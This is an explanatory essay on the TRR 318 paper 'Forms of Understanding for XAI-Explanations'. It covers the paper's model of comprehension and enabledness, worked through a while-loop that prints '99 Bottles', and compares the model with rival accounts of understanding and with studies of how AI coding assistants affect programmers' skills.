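# Comprehension and enabledness in the TRR 318 paper "Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations"

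## Where the paper came from and what question it asks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs and inner workings of AI systems understandable to people. Interest in it rose sharply in the late 2010s, and *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano et al., 2020) gives two causes. First, neural networks with many layers had become opaque even to experts, while their predictions were starting to matter in medicine and law. Second, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave citizens, as Rohlfing and colleagues read it, a basic right to transparency about algorithmic decisions. Computer scientists responded with a range of techniques. Shapley values, a common one, divide a model's prediction among its input features, so that a user can see how much each feature raised or lowered it.

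The usual justification for XAI research is that it helps people understand, but XAI researchers seldom say what understanding is. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2025) start from this problem. They write that the concept still lacks a clear definition and that scientists rarely investigate it for its own sake. They had put the point more strongly in a 2023 preprint of the article, *Forms of Understanding of XAI-Explanations*, where they wrote that experimental psychology does not treat understanding as a topic, has no scientific concept of it, and comes closest in its research on memory and problem solving. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, call understanding a central goal of the field and "an elusive concept that is difficult to target".

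The article's twenty researchers propose a model of the understanding a person can have after an explanation, and they ran no experiment. The model starts from a distinction between two kinds of understanding.

### The light switch

Heike Buhl, a psychologist at Paderborn University and one of the twenty, explains the distinction with a light switch in *Constructing Explainability* (2025), a brochure from TRR 318, the research centre where the group worked. If someone asks how to turn on the light, "Press the switch" is a good enough answer, because it enables them to do so. If they then ask how that works, the answer has to explain that pressing the switch moves a lever, which makes a connection and lets current flow to the lamp. Knowing to press the switch is enabledness, or knowing how, while knowing that the press closes a circuit is comprehension, or knowing that.

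Comprehension and enabledness can each be shallow or deep. Being able to press a switch is about as shallow as enabledness gets, while Buhl's example of deep enabledness is being able to design a lighting system. Shallow understanding is often enough in daily life, and Buhl extends this to AI. In *Understanding as a goal*, a Paderborn University press release about the group, Buhl says that most users need only a superficial understanding of an AI system when little is at stake. The press release gives no data for this judgement, but a diary study at the same centre lends it some support. TRR 318 reports that lay users in the study mostly made sense of AI systems by themselves and often did not need a formal explanation.

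The switch is an easy case, because the wording of each question shows which answer the person wants. Rohlfing and colleagues give a harder one, in which a person looking for work consults a system that has compared many similar clients, and the system recommends a very unusual combination of further training. The person may want reasons in order to dispute the recommendation, or may be content with it and want to know what to do next. After learning a little about the profession, they may want something different again. A designer who fixes the explanation in advance has to guess which of these the person will want.

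### Explaining as joint work

Rohlfing and colleagues wrote their paper as a framework for such cases, and the later article uses its vocabulary. The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, the explainee is the person who receives it, the explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is how the explainer presents it.

According to Rohlfing and colleagues, much XAI research assumes, without saying so, that the explanandum exists before anyone starts talking, that an accurate description of it is enough to produce understanding, and that understanding is enough to let the explainee act. These assumptions treat explainees as interchangeable. Rohlfing and colleagues instead propose co-construction, in which explainer and explainee work out together, over several turns, what needs explaining and what form of understanding is sufficient.

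Monitoring and scaffolding keep this going. Monitoring means watching the other person for signs of understanding or confusion, such as a nod, a puzzled look or a follow-up question, and comparing those signs with what one expected. Scaffolding is temporary help with something slightly beyond what a learner can manage alone. Developmental psychologists introduced the term for how adults help children with a task. Rohlfing and colleagues extend it to both partners, since an explainee can also supply what the explainer lacks.

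The evidence is better for monitoring. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. They treat this as a finding about interaction in general that researchers should still verify for explanatory dialogue. They also write that there is a lack of findings on which scaffolding mechanisms operate in such dialogue.

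They also put the process into symbols, slightly simplified here. Let C(t) be the explainee's conception of the explanandum at time t. The explainer can't access it directly and has to infer an estimate, M(t), from the explainee's signals. The explainer also has a goal, G(t), a model of what the explainee should come to understand. Explaining then means estimating the difference Δ(G(t), M(t)) and choosing the next move to reduce it. The goal has a time index because it can change mid-conversation, as it does for the job seeker.

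Their list of open questions includes how an explainer computes Δ, which seems hard to answer without first saying what kind of goal G is. A designer needs an account of the forms of understanding to know what to measure. If the goal is for the explainee to be able to turn on the light, the difference shows up in failed attempts, but if the goal is for the explainee to know about the circuit, it shows up in wrong answers.

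### From "enabling" to "enabledness"

All twenty people who co-wrote the framework went on to lead projects in TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre that the German Research Foundation funds at Paderborn and Bielefeld universities. The centre covers fields from computer science and linguistics to sociology and philosophy. Its first funding period began in July 2021.

The distinction was already in the centre's funding proposal, in a passage that the centre's research infrastructure project quotes on the INF Wiki's *Understanding* page. The proposal criticises the debate on explainable systems for reducing understanding to receiving "enough information", a phrase from the computer scientist Tim Miller, and ties understanding to what is relevant for the explainee. It distinguishes "enabling", meaning explanations in the context of choosing or performing an action, from "comprehension",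 a reflective awareness that may lead to a conceptual framework for something beyond immediate perception. The individual projects were expected to add further distinctions.

The proposal's term "enabling" became "enabledness" in the article. Enabling is a practice that happens in explaining, whereas enabledness is a state of the explainee and so could be tested. The article also defines comprehension more broadly. Buschmeier and colleagues keep the proposal's phrase about a conceptual framework but say that comprehension is this "at best", and they count knowledge of simple facts as shallow comprehension. The proposal's passage has no such scale of depth.

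The 2020 framework comes closer to one. In its abstract, Rohlfing and colleagues criticize XAI research for treating the explainee as passive, taking a narrow view of the social process, and assessing the explainee's understanding in an undifferentiated way. They develop the third criticism least. Where one would expect them to argue for it, they mostly argue that the explanandum in everyday talk is a "moving target". They add that everyday explanations range from instructions to storytelling and are associated with various forms of understanding. Later they give the example of a car. One can explain how it works mechanically or how to drive it, and for driving, only the mechanisms relevant to its use matter.

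The sentence that most resembles the later model comes near the end, where Rohlfing and colleagues write that understanding ranges from deep to partial and "from enabling a further action to comprehension of relationships and procedures". It contains both of the later article's dimensions but doesn't specify how they relate. It also places procedures under comprehension, which leaves open whether someone who comprehends a procedure can carry it out or only describe it. Rohlfing and colleagues concede that nobody knew well which forms of understanding people and AI systems could construct together, and call this a gap that XAI research should fill.

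### Twenty authors and three versions

The job of filling it went to a synthesis group, one of several that the centre set up across its projects. Members of the centre proposed the topics and joined the groups that interested them, and about twenty chose the one on understanding. According to TRR 318, they first broadly agreed on the concept, then split into smaller groups with guiding questions and brought their results back to the whole group for debate. Buhl was the psychologist in a small group with computer scientists, a mathematician, a linguist and a computational linguist, which asked how to describe the starting point and the development of understanding. Buhl, who helped to organise the whole group, calls the process very complex and says that it ran largely from the bottom up.

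The statement of author contributions credits all twenty authors with drafting, seven with the conception, and three (Buhl, Hendrik Buschmeier and Friederike Kern) with supervision. The parts differ in length, which Buschmeier and colleagues attribute to the subject matter and the amount of available research. The vocabulary is also inconsistent. In the preprint's section on people who know a great deal but can do little with it, the drafters write "deep understanding" where their own model calls for "deep comprehension". Eight of the twenty had also co-authored the 2020 framework. The article therefore extends the centre's theory through the work of people who already held it, so its agreement with that theory doesn't independently support it.

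The group posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 15 November 2023, a second on 29 May 2025 and a third on 2 October 2025. The paper then appeared in volume 94 of the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* (2025), as article 101419.

Between the first version and the journal version, the title changed by one word, from "Forms of Understanding *of* XAI-Explanations" to "Forms of Understanding *for* XAI-Explanations". Read literally, the old title is about understanding explanations, whereas the model is about what a person understands by means of them. The difference matters because someone can follow every step of an explanation and still have the wrong idea of the thing it explains. The preprint has the same ambiguity. Buschmeier and colleagues say at the outset that the explainee's goal is to understand the explanandum (the thing being explained), but in the closing discussion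 they define objective understanding as the understanding that explainees actually have of the explanans (the explanation itself).

The later version of the abstract also includes philosophy in its list of disciplines. The earlier one named only computer science, linguistics, sociology and psychology, even though the article is about knowing how and knowing that, terms philosophers have argued over since the 1940s.

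The third version added something more substantial, a section on a "classic XAI scenario" about a bank loan. In the earlier text, the conclusion comes right after the discussion of how understanding develops, and the two running examples are a loop in a computer program and the English present progressive tense. For almost two years, the article had no worked example of a person trying to understand an AI system's decision.

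### What the group counts as an explanation

The choice of examples was deliberate and follows from how Buschmeier and colleagues define their subject. They leave scientific explanations aside because these typically answer why-questions and aim at causal knowledge. Everyday explanations also answer questions such as what something is, where it is and how it works, so they convey more kinds of knowledge. They can be sophisticated, but simple, incomplete or inaccurate ones can also be good enough, and a long, complete answer may only annoy someone who wanted a single fact.

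The group's account of knowing how focuses on mental skills such as written division and programming, since physical skills such as cycling or knitting may need to be demonstrated as well as explained in words. The group uses the term XAI broadly, for any AI system that explains something to someone. This includes programs that teach programming loops or English grammar as well as programs that justify refusing a loan.

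This breadth gives the group a lot to draw on. Educational researchers have studied tutoring and classrooms for decades, and Buschmeier and colleagues base their two forms of understanding and the scale of depth largely on that literature. They want the result to be a heuristic that researchers can use to capture, analyse and even measure forms of understanding in XAI and elsewhere.

A tutor who explains a loop can run the program to check the explanation, and a language teacher can look the rule up in a grammar. When the explanandum is the output of a large neural network, however, the explainer may have nothing comparable to check against, since such networks are opaque even to experts. Buschmeier and colleagues do allow that understanding is not always factive, which means that a person can understand something through an account that is not strictly true. A crude account of electricity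 is harmless to someone using a light switch, because the light still comes on. But a false account of a loan refusal harms an applicant who wants to contest it, because the appeal will address the wrong reasons.

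## The four-field model, worked through one example

Buschmeier and colleagues define comprehension as conceptual knowledge, such as remembering facts about a theory or a routine. They call it explicit, meaning a person can put it into words and learn it from a book or a spoken lesson. Enabledness is the ability to perform simple or complex actions, mental or physical, competently and flexibly. At least part of it is tacit, so people who have it can't easily share it by talking.

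### Where the definitions come from

Both definitions draw on research about teaching. In 1996, Ton de Jong and Monica Ferguson-Hessler, who studied what people need to know to solve problems, distinguished conceptual, procedural, situational and strategic knowledge. Buschmeier and colleagues build on the first two. Comprehension corresponds to conceptual knowledge, which covers facts, concepts and principles. Enabledness corresponds to procedural knowledge, which covers the actions that turn one state of a problem into another, as when a pupil does a written division. The group prefers its own terms because it wants to tie them to everyday explanation.

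De Jong and Ferguson-Hessler also described qualities that either type of knowledge can have, and the group uses five of them. The first, level, gives the model its scale from shallow to deep. Shallow conceptual knowledge consists of symbols or formulas, while deep conceptual knowledge consists of concepts and the relations between them. For procedural knowledge, the scale runs from following a recipe to understanding what the action means while doing it.

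Structure is closely related to level, since experts organise their knowledge into hierarchies, while novices hold more isolated pieces. But Buschmeier and colleagues note that an explanation can leave someone with a false structure at a very deep level. Deep understanding in their sense can therefore be wrong, so a test of depth would have to check accuracy separately.

Through automation, a learner driver who at first follows spoken instructions step by step comes to drive without thinking about the steps. The skill improves but gets harder to explain. Modality is the medium of the knowledge. The group adds the body to words and pictures, as when a newcomer to a science learns how to hold a colour chart against a piece of dirt. Generality is the breadth of the domain, which may be one person's motives or the motives of people in general. Someone can be an expert in one domain and a novice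 in another.

The group's other main source is Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for classifying what teachers want students to learn. According to Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), Benjamin Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, started it so that universities could share test questions. Bloom's team published it in 1956, and Lorin Anderson, David Krathwohl and others revised it in 2001. The revised version has two dimensions, knowledge and cognitive process, because a learning objective has a noun and a verb. In "remember the law of supply and demand", the law is the knowledge and remembering is the process. The knowledge can be factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive (knowledge about thinking). The six processes, ordered roughly from simple to complex, are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

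Buschmeier and colleagues base their two forms of understanding on the types of knowledge, and their scale of depth on the processes. Factual and conceptual knowledge belong to comprehension, and procedural knowledge belongs to enabledness. They leave out metacognitive knowledge because they think it matters only when people explain thinking itself.

In the taxonomy, a pupil can remember a procedure without being able to apply it, such as when they can recite the steps of written division but can't divide. If procedural knowledge belongs to enabledness, this pupil has shallow enabledness. But if enabledness is an ability to act, as the group also says, the pupil may have none and only comprehend a little about division. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise reciting the steps would count as knowing how to divide.

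The processes are also only a rough guide to depth. Krathwohl writes that the revised version no longer requires a strict hierarchy, so the categories can overlap. For example, explaining is more complex than executing a procedure, even though explaining falls under "understand" and executing falls under the supposedly higher category "apply".

### What counts as deep

The model's diagram is a square with four fields, one for each combination of shallow or deep comprehension with shallow or deep enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues warn that this is a simplification because depth is continuous. Depth also depends on the domain, the explanation and the goal, so they give no fixed definition of deep understanding. Repairing a small program might be deep enabledness for someone in the first week of a course and routine for a professional. Two studies that report deep understanding may therefore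 have found different things, unless they share a domain and a goal.

The two axes are not independent, since the group holds that each form of understanding tends to lead to the other. Their description of how comprehension grows shows this link. At first, people can label or list things when the situation prompts them. Next, they can interpret or summarise by connecting what they know to something in front of them. In the third step, between shallow and deep comprehension, they can apply knowledge in a setting that doesn't prompt it, which the group says always leads to deeper enabledness as well.

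The depth of enabledness depends on how people use outside help, such as a web search, a chatbot or a colleague. Someone with shallow enabledness uses a few such resources in a fixed way, such as entering the same query every time. Someone with deeper enabledness knows several, considers which are available and how much time there is, and can choose well in an unfamiliar situation. Under this definition, steps learned by rote can't count as deep enabledness because they don't transfer to new situations. The definition works less well when the resource does most of the task. If a chatbot writes a whole program, for example, the program is little evidence of what its user can do.

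### Ninety-nine bottles

The group's main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles of Beer", with "liquid" in place of beer. It uses a while-loop, which makes the computer repeat a block of lines for as long as a condition holds. Students of programming often have trouble with these loops. With the lyrics shortened, the program looks like this:

```
1  counter = 99
2  while counter > 0:
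3      print counter, "bottles on the wall,"
4      print counter, "bottles;"
5      print "If one bottle should fall,"
6      counter = counter - 1
7      print counter, "bottles on the wall."
```

Before each verse, the computer checks whether the counter is above 0. If it is, the computer runs lines 3 to 7, and line 6 lowers the counter by 1. Tracing the program by hand gives 99 verses. In the last verse the counter starts at 1 and drops to 0, line 7 prints "0 bottles on the wall", and the next check fails.

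According to Buschmeier and colleagues, a person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, that the indented lines run each time the computer enters the loop, and that the condition is "counter > 0". Deep comprehension includes seeing that the song ends because the loop changes the number that the condition tests. It may also include noticing that the program prints the ungrammatical "1 bottles". In the same hand trace, this happens three times, once at the end of the verse that starts with 2 and twice at the start of the next. Someone with deep comprehension would also see other uses for the loop, such as retrying a download over a bad connection until the whole file arrives.

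Details like these are easy to get wrong even for people who know the material. Buschmeier and colleagues write in their text that the counter goes down as long as it is greater than 1, but their code uses 0. With 1 in the condition, the song would stop after 98 verses, with one bottle left.

In the paper, a person who can make the song start at 77, go down by 2 at each step or stop early has shallow enabledness. A person with deep enabledness could get rid of "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining several loops. The paper doesn't spell out this repair, which is harder than it looks. The loop has to stop two verses early, because the number changes in the middle of a verse and the verse for 2 already ends with "1 bottles". Stopping the loop only one verse early and writing the last verse separately with "bottle" would leave that error in place.

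The group also doesn't work out the results of the shallow edits. One of these edits makes the song go down by 2, and the person only has to replace the 1 in line 6 with a 2. In a hand trace, the counter then goes from 99 to 97 and on down to 1, which makes 50 verses. At 1 the condition still holds, so the computer runs the loop once more, subtracts 2 and ends the song with "-1 bottles on the wall". From an even starting number, the same edit would have ended the song at 0. The edit is easy to make, but to foresee the result a person has to know when the computer checks the condition and what happens to the counter between checks.

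A learner can explain why the song begins with 99 by pointing at line 1. To predict what the program would print after a change to line 1 or line 6, the learner has to go beyond what is visible, which Buschmeier and colleagues treat elsewhere in the article as deeper comprehension. A tutor could use the same edit to test both comprehension and enabledness, by asking the learner first to predict the new last line and then to make the change.

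### Novices

An explanation may start from shallow comprehension and shallow enabledness. The novice programmer in the article can use a while-loop to do something exactly three times, but doesn't know that a condition can also compare values that change, as in "a < b", and couldn't write such a condition. A second example is the English present progressive ("I am reading"). A beginner can form a few sentences with verbs that the teacher introduced in the "-ing" form, without knowing that the form marks a tense or when to use it. Learners whose first language is standard German may not even have the concept, because German grammar doesn't mark an action as in progress.

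An explainer who wants to build on what novices know must first find out what they know. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a set of questionnaires that Catherine Cole and colleagues published in 1986. One has true-or-false questions about the domain, and the others ask people how well they think they know it, how often they have used it, and about their attitudes. These would measure comprehension better than enabledness, since none of them asks people to do anything and frequent use is only an indirect sign of skill. Buschmeier and colleagues also list methods that come closer to measuring enabledness, such as giving people problems to solve or faults to find.

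Prior knowledge doesn't always make an explanation work better. "Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations" cites research by Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo, who found that explaining and prior knowledge interact in their effects on learning. Motivation also matters. A person who has found earlier explanations of digital technology hard to follow will probably expect the next one to be hard too.

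### Doing without being able to explain

Buschmeier and colleagues give self-taught programmers and native English speakers as examples of shallow comprehension with deep enabledness. Experienced programmers who taught themselves may write correct loop conditions without being able to justify them. Buschmeier and colleagues write that these programmers "can easily motivate" their choice, but they presumably meant "cannot", since they label this shallow comprehension. Native English speakers choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading", but most would struggle to say why. The group argues that such cases are few and that the most extreme version doesn't occur in real life.

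To detect this combination, "Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations" suggests giving people a task and then asking how or why they did it that way. People who succeed at the task but can't explain it probably have shallow comprehension. Processing time and the number of errors indicate how automatic a skill has become. A tester can gauge the depth of enabledness by varying the outside help. A task with nearly the same resources as during the explanation tests for shallow enabledness, while changed resources or a new use test whether the person can adapt.

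A person who can't explain something may still have some comprehension of it. Buschmeier and colleagues cite work by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues on learners who could neither solve certain mathematical problems nor explain their attempts. Some of these learners made gestures that contained information relevant to the correct solution, and they were more likely to benefit from further explanation. Buschmeier and colleagues credit them with initial comprehension that was still implicit, which contradicts the group's own definition of comprehension as always explicit. The group also writes that comprehension becomes explicit as it deepens, which would be more consistent with this example.

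"Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations" proposes testing shallow comprehension with tasks such as summarising, because it holds that the first two levels of the revised taxonomy need only rather shallow comprehension. But the second level, "understand", includes explaining as well as summarising, and the paper treats an inability to explain as a sign of shallow comprehension. A tester who used only the taxonomy's levels would therefore place a good summary and a good explanation at the same level.

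### Explaining without being able to do

The opposite case is a person who has learned a lot about spinning yarn by hand. They know the types of spinning wheel, the properties of fibres and the basic steps for turning them into a stable thread. But they can't spin well because they don't know how much twist the yarn should have, how fast to draw out the fibre or how to correct mistakes. In the language example, a learner knows what the present progressive is for and how to form it but can't produce it spontaneously in conversation.

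The programming example is less convincing. In it, a programmer fully grasps the stopping criterion but can't write it recursively, meaning as a procedure that calls itself. Recursion is a concept of its own, so the programmer may lack comprehension as well as practice.

Buschmeier and colleagues call deep comprehension with shallow enabledness rare, but then describe it as a persistent problem that often occurs in education. Psychologists call it inert knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The German review *Träges Wissen* ("Inert Knowledge", 1996) sorts explanations for it into three types. In the first, people have usable knowledge but fail to use it, for example because they don't monitor and direct their own thinking well. In the second, people don't hold the knowledge in a form they can apply. Defenders of the third argue that all knowledge is tied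 to the contexts in which people acquire it, so it is no surprise when they fail to use it elsewhere.

The would-be spinner fits the second type, because practice has not yet turned the facts into a skill. The group's other example is a student who knows about learning strategies but doesn't recognise that a classroom problem calls for them. In Krathwohl's summary of the revised taxonomy, some knowledge of when strategies apply is metacognitive, the category the group left out. The omission may therefore matter more than the group suggests, since people who can't tell when to use their knowledge will look as if they had learned only facts.

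The group proposes no separate test for this combination. Their task with a follow-up question would detect it if a person explained well but failed the task. The result wouldn't show, though, whether the person needed practice, a reason to make the effort or a more familiar setting, and an explainer would have to respond differently to each.

### Experts and agency

Experts have both deep comprehension and deep enabledness. An expert programmer easily finds and writes the right stopping criterion, and can relate it to the theory of iterative algorithms and the demands of the particular program. An expert on English uses the progressive correctly and can explain why it is right in a given sentence, invent new examples for a beginner, and describe common errors of native speakers.

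To test for this, Buschmeier and colleagues would put people in unfamiliar situations where they have to use what they know, because recalling facts is not enough. They take this idea from *What Is Understanding?*, a book chapter on teaching in which Perkins defines understanding as a "flexible performance capability" and looks for it in tasks that go beyond routine. One teacher, about to introduce the classification of plants and animals, asked students to classify the contents of a junk drawer using a system they devised themselves. The task worked because it was new to them, and it would have revealed little if they had already done it five times. Perkins adds that people who work through such a task very likely come to understand more, so an AI system that used one to check understanding would probably change the understanding it was measuring.

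The criterion alone doesn't separate experts from native speakers. Perkins argues that native speakers meet it, since they can correct ungrammatical sentences and even break the rules in interesting ways. Perkins calls this an "enactive" understanding of grammar and contrasts it with a "reflective" understanding, which includes the ability to talk about the rules. A tester who wants to find the group's experts therefore has to include a task that requires explaining.

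The group connects deep understanding of both forms with agency. They review about ten definitions of agency and rely most on Don Passey and colleagues' definition of digital agency as the ability to "control and adapt to a digital world". When Buschmeier and colleagues restate this as the ability to control and adapt the digital environment, they drop the word "to" after "adapt". In their version people change their environment, whereas on a natural reading of the original they also adjust to it.

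"Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations" is less clear about how agency relates to understanding. The abstract calls deep comprehension and deep enabledness a prerequisite for agency. Later, the paper says that a high degree of both "is agency", and at one point that a "mid to high degree" of each is needed. The closing discussion adds further requirements, including a healthy distrust of AI and the power to overcome discrimination that technology has helped to entrench.

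The claim that understanding is a prerequisite for agency is easier to defend than the stronger claim that deep understanding is the same as agency. A programmer may understand every line of an employer's software and still not have permission to change it. If understanding is only a prerequisite, testing it is not enough to show that an explanation has given people control, and evaluators also have to find out what people are in a position to do with what they have understood.

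## Can a person know how without knowing that? The model and its rivals

The model's square allows any combination of comprehension and enabledness, but Buschmeier and colleagues expect few people in the two corners where one is high and the other low. They think that the two depend on each other and that one rarely develops far without the other. They call this intertwinement.

Their main argument is about learning and uses the idea of bootstrapping, which comes from research on how children acquire language. Progress at one level, such as the sounds of words, helps progress at another, such as grammar. Similarly, people who apply an idea to a new situation come to comprehend it better, and people who learn about the hidden workings of something get better at using it. A novice who can already handle code might change the sample program and watch what happens. Another, who knows some syntax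 but no computer science, might work out the output on paper. The group expects both to understand more afterwards, but offers bootstrapping only as a possible mechanism and gives no evidence for it from explanations.

They also argue that even shallow comprehension can be observed only through abilities, and that these abilities are signs of enabledness too. A teacher can't see that a pupil comprehends a loop until the pupil summarises it, answers a question about it or changes it.

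Their last argument is the weakest. They cite work by the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, who argue that language production and language comprehension share neural representations. But "comprehension" in that work means following what someone else says. Fluent people can both speak and listen without knowing any grammar, so an overlap between the two is little evidence that knowing how to speak overlaps with knowing the rules.

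### Three paths

The group doesn't expect comprehension and enabledness to increase at the same pace. A diagram in the paper illustrates three paths that people might take as their enabledness grows, but it doesn't plot data.

On one path, automation, comprehension may fade while enabledness deepens. Highly proficient bilinguals, for example, become unaware of the rules they follow when switching languages.

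On another path, people rely on outside resources and their comprehension does not increase. A user with no programming skills can run a script by putting ready-made commands in the right place, and may be able to do it again in a slightly different setting. Buschmeier and colleagues think this approach has limits.

On the remaining path, understanding develops in steps. For example, someone learning English fills in missing forms of "to be" and missing "-ing" endings, with help from a textbook or tutor, and gets better at it. Their comprehension is weaker than their ability at first, but reaches the same level after further explanation.

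Comprehension can therefore fall, stay level or rise late while enabledness grows, so the claim that the two are intertwined rules out little. The group does exclude one combination, shallow comprehension with intermediate to deep enabledness, which it says has no real-life cases. Yet on the stepwise path, the language learner's comprehension is below the intermediate level while enabledness keeps rising. Without an agreed scale, it is hard to say whether this learner is a counterexample.

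### Understanding as a set of abilities

If comprehension only ever shows in abilities, XAI researchers could talk about abilities instead. Speith and colleagues propose roughly this. They want a concept of understanding that draws on the disciplines involved in XAI, covers the different needs of different people, can be tested empirically, and clarifies how understanding contributes to aims such as fairness. They argue that abilities meet all four criteria, and sort the relevant ones into six clusters: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change the result, explaining, and designing.

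Their running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant who suspects unfair treatment needs to assess whether an attribute such as gender influenced the ranking. An auditor needs to go further and predict reliably that the system will keep meeting a chosen standard of fairness. A developer who has to repair an unfair system needs to intervene in it. The approach is strongest here because naming the ability nearly specifies how to test for it, whereas telling an evaluator to look for "deep comprehension" gives much less guidance.

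Speith and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people may understand something but be unable to show it, since explaining takes language and intervening usually takes some physical capacity. The second is that people may appear to have an ability without understanding anything, for instance by parroting an explanation. Speith and colleagues reply that they are offering a useful concept for XAI, not a theory of what understanding ultimately is, and that parroting isn't explaining. A tester can detect parroting by asking for the explanation in other words. The philosopher Maya Krishnan raises the third and more radical objection, that researchers should aim directly at fairness and similar goals and avoid vague concepts like understanding. Speith and colleagues answer that many of these goals require the same abilities, so it is useful to describe the abilities separately.

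The two accounts are more similar than they look. Speith and colleagues put explaining and intervening on the same level of their hierarchy because someone can change a system without being able to explain how it works, or explain it without having the technical skill to change it. This is nearly the same as the distinction between comprehension and enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues cite the proposal in their conclusion but don't discuss it.

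### What philosophers would dispute

Buschmeier and colleagues assume that understanding something from an explanation means knowing something, though they mention that philosophers disagree. Stephen Grimm points out that knowledge can be easy to get and can consist of isolated items, while Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding requires connecting such items into a structured whole. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of their income. The applicant now knows why the bank refused, but on a view like Zagzebski's, they don't yet understand why, because they can't relate income to the other things the bank considered.

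The group sets this debate aside and calls the differences "marginal at best". But much of the difference reappears in the group's own scale, where deep comprehension consists of well-connected concepts. Zagzebski could accept that description and still deny that shallow comprehension is a kind of understanding. For a designer choosing what an explanation should achieve, this disagreement is mostly about words.

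The dispute over knowing how is harder to set aside, and the article discusses neither side of it. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who made the distinction famous in the 1940s, denied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. His main argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required first considering some truth about how to act, nobody could ever begin. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly, so doing it intelligently would require first considering another truth, and so on without end.

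In their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend the opposite view. They argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride, and thinking of that way in a practical manner. They reply to Ryle that people can act on what they know without considering it first, as when someone turns a doorknob to leave a room. They also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

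Each view raises a problem for the four-field model. If Ryle is right, we have no general reason to expect skilled action to require comprehension. If Stanley and Williamson are right, native speakers know truths about English in a form they can't put into words, so the group is wrong to equate knowing that with what people can say. The pianist example is a problem for the group's definition of enabledness as both knowing how and an ability. The group could keep the model without the philosophical labels, since a designer mainly needs to know what people can say and what they can do.

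### One thing to measure or two

Even if comprehension can be observed only through abilities, it need not be an ability. Doctors often detect an infection only by its symptoms, but the infection is not the symptoms. This comparison doesn't settle how many things an evaluator has to measure, because that depends on whether people can do well on some tasks while doing badly on others.

For the bottle song, an evaluator could set two groups of tasks, one in which people say what the loop does and predict its output, and another in which they edit or repair the program. If scores on both always rose and fell together, a single scale would be enough. But if some form of help raised one score and lowered the other, an evaluator who measured only one would misjudge the help. That result would justify keeping two axes in a practical model, which is all the group needs. It wouldn't prove that there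 are two kinds of mental state, because Speith and colleagues could describe it as gaining one ability and losing another.

### Native speakers and programmers with AI

Most native English speakers can use the progressive correctly in sentences they have never heard before, but can't state the rule for it. Such flexible transfer counts as deep enabledness in the model. If comprehension has to be explicit, these speakers are a counterexample to the claim that deep enabledness requires deep comprehension. The group could answer that the speakers comprehend the rule implicitly. But then the evidence for their comprehension is the flexible use itself, and the claim becomes true by definition.

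Buschmeier and colleagues do have an independent argument. A person must already know something about a problem to choose the best resource for it or to ask a chatbot a good question. This is plausible, but it supports only the claim that enabledness needs some comprehension. The group moves between that claim and the stronger one that deep enabledness needs deep comprehension.

A better defence is to narrow the claim to complex actions that people learn from explanations, which are the group's subject. Nobody learns a first language that way, so on this reading native speakers aren't a counterexample, and the claim can be tested by experiment. An experiment could let people succeed at a task without comprehending it, then see how well they handle a new one. AI coding assistants make such experiments easy. The experiments below weren't designed to test the four-field model, and Buschmeier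 and colleagues don't discuss them, so applying their results to the model is a matter of interpretation.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All 26 programmers in this AI group finished the second task within the 35-minute limit, compared with 22 of the 26 who worked alone, but the AI group was not significantly faster on average. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010).

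The quiz covered concepts, code reading and debugging. The gap was largest for debugging, which depends at least as much on enabledness as on comprehension. How people used the assistant also seems to matter. The four participants who had it do all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

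*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the group's claim because, unlike Shen and Tamkin's study, it asked participants to write a further program. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered twelve questions about what their own code contained and what it did. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend the game without the agent by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button.

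The agent users built the first version faster and more accurately, but comprehended it much less (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Accuracy on the first version also predicted comprehension only weakly, which is a good reason to measure task success and comprehension separately.

In the extension task, the agent users did not do much better than the others, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of their first version. Students with higher comprehension scores extended their games more successfully, as one would expect if comprehension and enabledness are intertwined, but this is only a correlation because experimenters cannot randomly assign comprehension. The agent users also kept up with students who comprehended far more, apparently because they had better code to build on. That looks like the path on which outside resources let people do more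 while their comprehension stays the same. But adding three features to a familiar game requires only modest transfer, so the result leaves open whether deep enabledness is possible without comprehension.

These tests may partly measure memory, and remembering a line of code is shallow comprehension at best. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one piece of code alone and produce another with a language model, then look for errors the experimenter had planted. Participants took about 25 minutes on average when working alone and under 15 with the model. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code from the model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. But they credited memory of the original for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% of those they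 found in the model's code.

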